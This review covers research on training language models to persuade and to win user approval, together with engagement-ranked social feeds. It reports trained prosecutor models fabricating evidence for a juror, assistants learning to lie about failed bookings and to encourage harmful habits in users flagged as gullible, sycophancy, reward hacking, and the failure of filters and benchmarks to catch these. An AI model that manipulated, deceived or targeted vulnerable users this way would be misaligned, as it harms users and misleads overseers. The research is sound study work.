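In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used measured belief change to decide which response was better. They took arguments from an earlier Anthropic study and paired those about the same claim when one had changed readers' ratings by over two points more than the other. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to be persuasive, then on persuasive arguments to imitate, and finally on the pairs.

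In the experiment, 835 US residents read texts on ten political questions. Training the model to imitate arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy training alone. The researchers had predicted that the pairs would increase it further, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that training on belief change doesn't work. Dalmiere and colleagues say they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent, and that the pairs came from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate. They did not preregister the study. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than neutral ones, whereas in the British experiments a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points.

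The results are also the opposite of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their reward model helped, while imitating about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the reward model scored the assistant's own drafts in the current conversation, while the pairs were a fixed set of arguments written by others.

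### Bayesian persuasion and simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply the assistant tries, so researchers have used simulated users instead of people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, uses Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs when they see the message, and then chooses the action they consider best.

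Suppose that 20 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. A prosecutor wins no convictions by revealing nothing and 20 by revealing everything. But the prosecutor could order a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, so that 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants test positive. The judge knows the error rate, gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and convicts all 40. The prosecutor has won twice as many convictions as by revealing everything, without lying, by choosing how much the judge can learn.

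However, the judge's belief is 50 per cent for 40 defendants and zero for the other 60, so it still averages the original 20 per cent. This holds for any rule the sender chooses, because in this theory the receiver's beliefs after the message must average out to the belief before it. A sender can gain by changing what such a receiver does, but cannot shift the receiver's average belief.

When an assistant is rewarded for shifting users' beliefs, it can learn to move them towards a claim on average in two main ways, and the reward is the same for both. It can correct mistaken beliefs with good evidence, or it can choose, slant or invent evidence in ways that users fail to allow for.

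Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for claims from online debates. A larger Llama model read its messages and chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was the smaller model's score from the chosen position minus the score it would have had without sending a message. Training raised the average gain in three-round conversations from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale.

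The trained sender also did better against two receivers not used in training, so it had not just learned the quirks of one model. With one of two training methods, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. Before training, the same sender moved Mistral about six times as far as Llama. A gain against a simulated user is therefore a poor guide to how far a person would move.

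Cheng and You report that their trained model put more information into its messages. In an open-ended debate, it is hard to tell how much of that information is true, because a model can introduce any claim.

### Training a prosecutor to convince a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by giving the persuader a fixed list of evidence. They used 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey records, 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. One model played the prosecutor and saw the evidence. Another played a juror, who saw a description of the case and whatever the prosecutor chose to present. The prosecutor sent three messages, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The researchers told the prosecutor to be honest about the evidence and told the juror that any evidence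 the prosecutor revealed was true.

The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief in the defendant's guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third message, and f is a score for writing in the required format. The evidence list does not appear in the formula. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn juror started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutors were two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each trained for 100 steps.

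The average belief shift against the stubborn juror rose during training from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The juror started at 0.1, so a shift of 0.86 puts it at 0.96, which means the trained prosecutors convinced a sceptical juror in nearly every case. The models also invented more evidence, going from about one piece per game before training to more than six afterwards. After training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73 per cent of games against the neutral juror.

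One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

Wei and colleagues counted fabrication as one of 11 "misaligned" strategies. The others include distorting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe, impersonating an authority and misstating the burden of proof. The number of these strategies a model used in each game rose by more than 25 per cent. This figure is harder to interpret than the count of fabrications because the list does not match the usual idea of manipulation very well. Appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and claims of scarcity count as acceptable, while telling the juror that the defendant is 90 per cent likely to be guilty counts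 as coercion.

Both trained models also fabricated substantially more in two settings they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The larger model more than doubled its number of fabrications. The nutrition test had only 28 games, but the result still suggests that the models learned something more general than how to win trials.

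The same language model that played the juror also did the counting. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts on 30 transcripts, but they reviewed its answers instead of labelling the transcripts from scratch, which may have made agreement more likely.

### Why fabrication increased

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to find out which strategies the reward favoured, adjusting for the strength of each case and the experimental set-up. False information, distorted evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a large belief shift. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so an honest prosecutor could have earned reward too, but the formula gave no extra reward for honesty.

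This differs from what Hackenburg and colleagues found with people, for whom false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. The difference may arise because the juror had been told to trust the evidence and could not check it, so an invented witness was as persuasive as a real one and the prosecutor could invent as many as it needed. People can doubt a claim or look it up. A user who trusts an assistant's claims without checking them is closer to the juror's position, though nobody has run this kind of training with people in the juror's place.

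Wei and colleagues also asked whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. They collected invented claims from before, during and after training and had each version of the model judge whether they were true, with access to the evidence list. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. So the models presented some false claims that they could identify as false and others that they could not.

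### What reduced the fabrication and what did not

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, all against the stubborn juror. The table gives the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game.

| Remedy | When measured | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
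| Rules and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Rules and a penalty | After 200 training steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and a penalty | After 200 training steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Training to detect fabrication | After 100 training steps | Almost none | Almost none |

The written rules defined 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. For the clean examples, the researchers collected 614 transcripts without any forbidden strategy and trained the model to imitate them. Both measures helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once the models were trained on belief shift. In some transcripts, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument. The models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved than the others.

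The penalty changed the reward itself:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3n

Here n is the number of different forbidden strategies that the judging model finds in the game. Each one lowers the reward by 0.3, the same as a drop of 30 percentage points in the juror's belief. Fabrication can still get a higher reward than honest argument. Suppose that honest argument would raise the stubborn juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.5, and invented evidence would raise it to 0.9. Ignoring the format score, the reward is 0.4 for honest argument and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for fabrication. Because n counts kinds of strategy, inventing a second witness doesn't lower the reward any further. That may be one reason the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than fabrication and other distortions.

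The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Their belief shift grew by 27.3 and 26.0 per cent, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent without the penalty. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the increases were larger, at 31.0 and 48.5 per cent, and the models used misaligned strategies even less. This brought the small models to a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar for a 14-billion-parameter model and with a different model as the juror.

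The same judging model set the penalty and measured the result, so the prosecutors could have learned to write things that it overlooks. People reviewed 30 transcripts, including some from models trained with the penalty, and overall agreement was high. This makes that explanation less likely, but the sample is small.

The researchers also tried to teach the models to recognise fabrication, reasoning that a model might stop inventing evidence if it could tell that it was doing so. During reinforcement learning, the models practised telling real evidence from false. The examples included their own earlier fabrications and real evidence with one detail changed, so that the models could not rely on length or style. Their accuracy became nearly perfect, but they still fabricated evidence. They used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as models without the detection training, though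 Wei and colleagues do not give a separate count of invented claims for these models. Models trained with the penalty used far fewer misaligned strategies but were not significantly better at recognising a fabrication. Detection training taught the models to answer a true-or-false question correctly, but their reward for arguing still depended only on the juror's belief and the format.

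## How training on user approval can teach manipulation

The prosecutor models in the Old Bailey experiments earned reward directly for changing a juror's belief. Developers more often train on approval, either from paid raters or from users themselves, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. But people's approval depends on what they believe and want at the time, and an assistant's replies can change both. Training on approval can therefore create an influence incentive, meaning the assistant can score higher by changing the user.

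### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this incentive mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R is fixed in this model, but in a dynamic-reward decision process it can change with the person's cognitive state θ (their preferences, beliefs and emotions). R_θ is the reward that a person in state θ would give. An action can change θ as well as s, so the same action may earn a different reward later.

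Their main example is a system that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob objects to the content at first, so showing it once scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives +100 each time. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the content at each of H steps scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Influencing Bob produces no net gain or loss over two steps and a net gain over any longer horizon. Over three steps the total is +100, although it would be −300 if scored by Bob's original preferences. The reward is based only on Bob's reaction to each item, and the formula has no term for his beliefs.

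Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a person whose preferences can change permanently. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then the change increases total reward over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at first.

A system trained with a short horizon can still learn to manipulate users. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so it scores best when only the next step counts. A longer horizon would include the lost trust, but it would also allow the system to be rewarded for slower kinds of influence.

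### Why the original preferences are not a safe standard

Judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the start can still reward the system for manipulating him. If he starts out disliking conspiracy content, the system does best by leaving him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system does best by showing him more, and by drawing him back in if he loses interest on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then the system will have kept him wanting the same content.

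Judging an assistant by a user's original preferences can even push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet. He then hates the life and would score it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

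Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Can reward changing them, as with Bob |
| Final | Those the person has at the end, applied to every step | Influencing Bob pays even with a horizon of one |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
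| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, counting only the next step | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
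| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have; none may prefer inaction | In Bob's case, permits only inaction |

All eight objectives either reward some influence that the person would object to or are too cautious to be very useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest there may be no straightforward solution. They compare standard training on human ratings to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

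The mathematics also doesn't distinguish bad influence from good. If Bob hates exercise at first and comes to value it, the same numbers could describe the effect of a good coach, and most people would want the system to persist.

These are invented examples with known preferences, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how often it matters. They also describe the best possible policy, which real training may never find. An assistant that already has safety training might never try the harmful behaviour, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

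### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and built four settings in which simulated users sometimes approve of harmful replies.

| Setting | What earns approval | What the assistant learned |
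|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user tries something harmful and enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

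Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing pairs of replies to compare. The updated assistant held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

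Before training, the assistant almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained assistant calls the plan clever and advises watching the stock so that nobody notices.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. According to one user's background, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, but the model still concluded that taking it was in the user's interest. The training had never included written reasoning, so this distortion was a side effect.

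The same behaviours emerged in three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small model. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in 2026 with a stronger model. A stronger model's safety training might be harder to undo, or the model might be better at working out which users will reward harmful replies.

### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Real users of a therapy chatbot would often prefer a difficult truth to encouragement. So in a second experiment, the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Before each conversation, the assistant read a short background note that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

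When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earns more approval than treating all users alike. It also makes the harm hard to find, since a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations would expect to see only one with a gameable user.

Standard tests also failed to detect the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran existing benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The assistant trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as it had before training. The test questions contained no sign of a gameable user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. The benchmarks also weren't designed to detect manipulation, and the researchers knew of no suitable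 public test for it.

### Why safety data and filters did not fix it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. In the therapy setting, it improved the benchmark scores without reducing the harm, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the safety training had worked.

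They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the assistant could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none worked reliably, and they failed for two reasons.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful. In a companion post to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception*, the researchers explain that the assistant could still learn from the mild replies that passed the filter. The slightly more encouraging of these got higher ratings, and the assistant extrapolated to extreme encouragement. By the end, the filter was removing nearly every therapy conversation. If this explanation is right, removing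 every harmful example from the training data isn't enough, because the ratings of harmless examples can still teach the assistant harmful behaviour.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm. It stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would soon discover a lie about a booking, but might never realise that the assistant had talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

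### How realistic the experiment was

The researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. Outside the simulation, booking tools don't fail every time, and harmful choices don't reliably lead to better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They add that if 2 per cent of users are enough for it to emerge, only a small minority of real users need to reward harmful replies. The companion post argues that the number of such conversations matters more than the percentage, and that a popular product could supply enough of them even if they were rare.

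That reply works only if the assistant can tell who is vulnerable, and the background notes made this easy. A critic on an online forum objected that the researchers had in effect told the model whom to manipulate. Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead researchers, agreed that the notes were a poor design choice but doubted that they had helped the assistant learn manipulation, because a model with safety training is initially more careful with someone described as gullible.

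Follow-up experiments mostly support Carroll. In one, the only difference between the notes was the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to manipulate users who liked red, even faster than it had learned to manipulate users in the original experiment. In another, the first messages gave only faint clues. With only one message to go on, the assistant had trouble telling users apart, but it managed over two turns. In the hardest version, nothing distinguished the users until they replied. The assistant then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

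However, half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable. The proportion matters most when the assistant can't tell users apart. If 2 per cent are gameable and the assistant has to treat everyone alike, manipulation increases total approval only if it gains more than 49 times as much approval from each gameable user as it loses from each of the others. Carroll agreed that the question needs experiments in which no clue identifies vulnerable users perfectly.

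Williams and colleagues also cited a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). It reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. This evidence is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code for a task in which models answered questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the story. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to be right.

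When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They corrected only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with people. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common in practice and that real raters also lack time to check long sources.

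Carroll worked on both the critique and the simulated-user experiments. The critique doesn't dispute that training on feedback can reward misleading people, but it means the case for manipulation depends more on simulated users. It also suggests that a model has much less incentive to mislead raters who can check its answers. Users often can't check the advice they ask for, especially when the consequences come later.

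### When human ratings amplify sycophancy

Sycophancy is a milder failure than encouraging theft, and researchers understand better how ratings cause it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who states a false belief and an assistant that may agree with it or correct it. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each reply by the rule

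new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward for the reply and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies > average of e^(βr) over correcting replies

with both averages taken over replies from the assistant before this training. When β is small, the condition is simply that agreeing replies earn more reward on average.

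Suppose the assistant agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time. If every agreeing reply scores 1 and every correction scores 0, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 76 per cent.

Average scores can be misleading when training is strong, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Now suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially flattering one, scores 5. Corrections average 1 and agreeing replies average 0.5. With weak training (β = 0.1), agreement falls slightly, from 30 to 29 per cent. With strong training (β = 1), it rises to 71 per cent, nearly all of it the flattering kind. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the first stage of training, would expect agreement to fall.

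The tilt in the reward comes from the raters. If the reward model can represent their preferences exactly, agreeing replies earn more on average when

average of log(P / (1 − P)) > 0

where P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction, and the average covers all such pairs. Raters need not share the user's mistake, since they may just find agreement kinder. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, which is how a thumbs-up works, but they haven't tested this.

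The researchers tested whether reward models favour agreement with users' mistakes. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

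Evidence from the human ratings themselves is more reassuring. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets that developers use for training, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, with gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. But for false claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to capture diverse values.

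These results are compatible with the theory because it applies to each question separately. Even if ratings barely favour agreement overall, training on them can make an assistant more sycophantic about someone's quarrel with their sister while making it more accurate about history.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, without further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Models evidently adjust their agreement to information about the user, and training on approval could reinforce this tendency.

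Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but didn't train a model with it. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement even when the reply only implies it, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### What a forecast would add

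In the simulated-user experiments, the assistant had to try a harmful tactic by chance before training could reinforce it. This happened quickly because even mild encouragement raised its ratings, so training could move it gradually towards extreme encouragement. Some tactics can't be learned gradually because they work only as a whole. For example, spending three messages building trust before making a recommendation may not raise ratings if the assistant does only part of it. If the full sequence occurs by chance in one conversation in 100,000, it has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing at all in 5,000 conversations.

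An assistant that could forecast its effect on a given user wouldn't have to wait for that accident. It could imagine several approaches, estimate how the user would respond to each, and use the most promising one in their first conversation. It could also rule out approaches likely to make the user suspicious without first getting thumbs-downs for them. And it could use what people write to estimate who is vulnerable, whereas the assistant in the experiments had to learn from ratings which clues mattered.

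This is an inference from how the training works. Nobody appears to have compared approval training with and without such a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model comes closest, but it could only choose among drafts that followed the same strategy. Many tactics chosen using today's inaccurate forecasts would fail with real users, but an assistant that kept learning from users' reactions could drop those and keep the ones that worked.

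## What happened when feeds and chatbots were optimised for engagement

The assistants in the approval experiments talked to simulated users, but social media companies have optimised for the reactions of real people for more than a decade. Their feeds rank posts or videos by predictions of how each user will respond. The companies usually predict some form of engagement, meaning behaviour they can record, such as clicks, comments or viewing time. YouTube and Facebook both found that their chosen measure favoured material they didn't want, and changed it more than once.

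### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 statement to video creators, YouTube admitted that this had rewarded videos that got clicks, for instance with suggestive thumbnails, even if viewers then stopped watching. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search results later that year. The new target was the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including on any videos they watched afterwards, which in Carroll and colleagues' terms is a longer horizon.

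YouTube's views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while viewing time rose. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and noted that it would also bring in more revenue. But people sometimes regret what they watch. In a 2021 account of the system, YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each person would have given. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to test the predictions.

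This model is the closest in the history of feeds to a belief forecaster, because it predicts what a person would report about their own state of mind. But Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube added a separate judgement about quality. Human evaluators rate whether videos are misleading or harmful, a model extends their ratings to the whole site, and the system demotes videos it classes as borderline. After these demotions began in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

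YouTube seems to have lost little by this. The company reports that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. However, the Mozilla Foundation argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. The surveys also didn't settle what to measure. Fortune (2019) reported in April that YouTube was planning another measure, "quality watch time", and had not yet decided how it would work.

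### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a similar change in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. Facebook said the change was meant to improve wellbeing, and expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site.

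Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents that became public in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had been declining through 2017, and that the company feared people would eventually leave. It adopted a points system for what it called meaningful social interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. According to KEYT, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust these weights.

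The table applies the weights to two invented posts and leaves out the multipliers.

| Response | Points each | Holiday photo | Attack on a rival party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| Total points | | 210 | 570 |

The attack gets more than twice the points with a fifth of the likes, because a comment earns 30 points whether it is sympathetic or insulting. People may value comments from friends, as the survey found, but Facebook could not learn from it what sort of comments people would write once the feed favoured posts that attracted comments.

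The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But when Facebook surveyed people in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse, and its data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. People who wrote posts for a living also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

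Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that from 2017 Facebook's feed ranking counted an "angry" reaction as much as five likes. A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018, and in 2019 its researchers confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. It cut the weight to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one document, their activity did not change.

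Other corrections were less successful. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after being halved. The company also removed a bonus for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, at first only for posts about health and civic matters. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was unwilling to extend this change if it significantly reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. One reason given in an internal proposal to extend it to all content was that the classifier meant to recognise civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence or unrest.

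These documents are a selection, and many of their findings rest on comparisons that outsiders can't examine. Facebook replied that political divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower finding about which posts its formula favoured.

### An independent audit of X

Outside researchers collected the evidence on Twitter, now X. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the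 effect of the ranking from the effect of choosing to follow angry people.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the unranked ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political posts less than the unranked ones, by 0.18. The system correctly predicted that people would respond to these posts, but responding to a post does not necessarily mean wanting to see it.

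Milli and colleagues then reordered the same posts by what users said they wanted, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. The new ranking may therefore have made a different problem worse, because users saw fewer opposing views. The study had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

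In a more recent study of X, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that the ranking gives special weight to the chance that a user will reply, and treats engagement as a proxy for the user's interests (Stanford University, 2026). People reply to posts they dislike, so the feed can fill up with them. On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, researchers tested an engagement ranking on 2,000 Americans around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with showing the latest posts first. A third feed, which gave the most extreme users less influence, reduced the outrage, and after the election people enjoyed it more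 than the engagement feed.

### Whether feeds changed what people believed

All of this concerns what people saw. The evidence that it changed their opinions is much weaker.

The largest experiments were run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election by academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one that replaced the ranked feed with one showing the latest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another, in which 23,377 people were shown less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content fell to 36 per cent of what they saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures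 of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that the first group of three experiments, each lasting three months, had no notable effect on political attitudes.

These studies had large samples, but nearly everyone in them had been using a ranked feed for years. If the feed had already shaped whom they followed and what they thought, changing it for three months might not undo that. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the chronological experiment, so the control group wasn't seeing the usual ranking.

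Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. Among the 1,206 who normally used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share with an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president rose by 7.4 percentage points. Among the 3,759 who normally used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no measurable effect, although this group was three times as large.

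The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after the ranking was turned off. So the null results from 2020 don't show that ranking has no effect. Still, the effect was modest, about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, though they measured different attitudes. Turning the ranking on or off didn't change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

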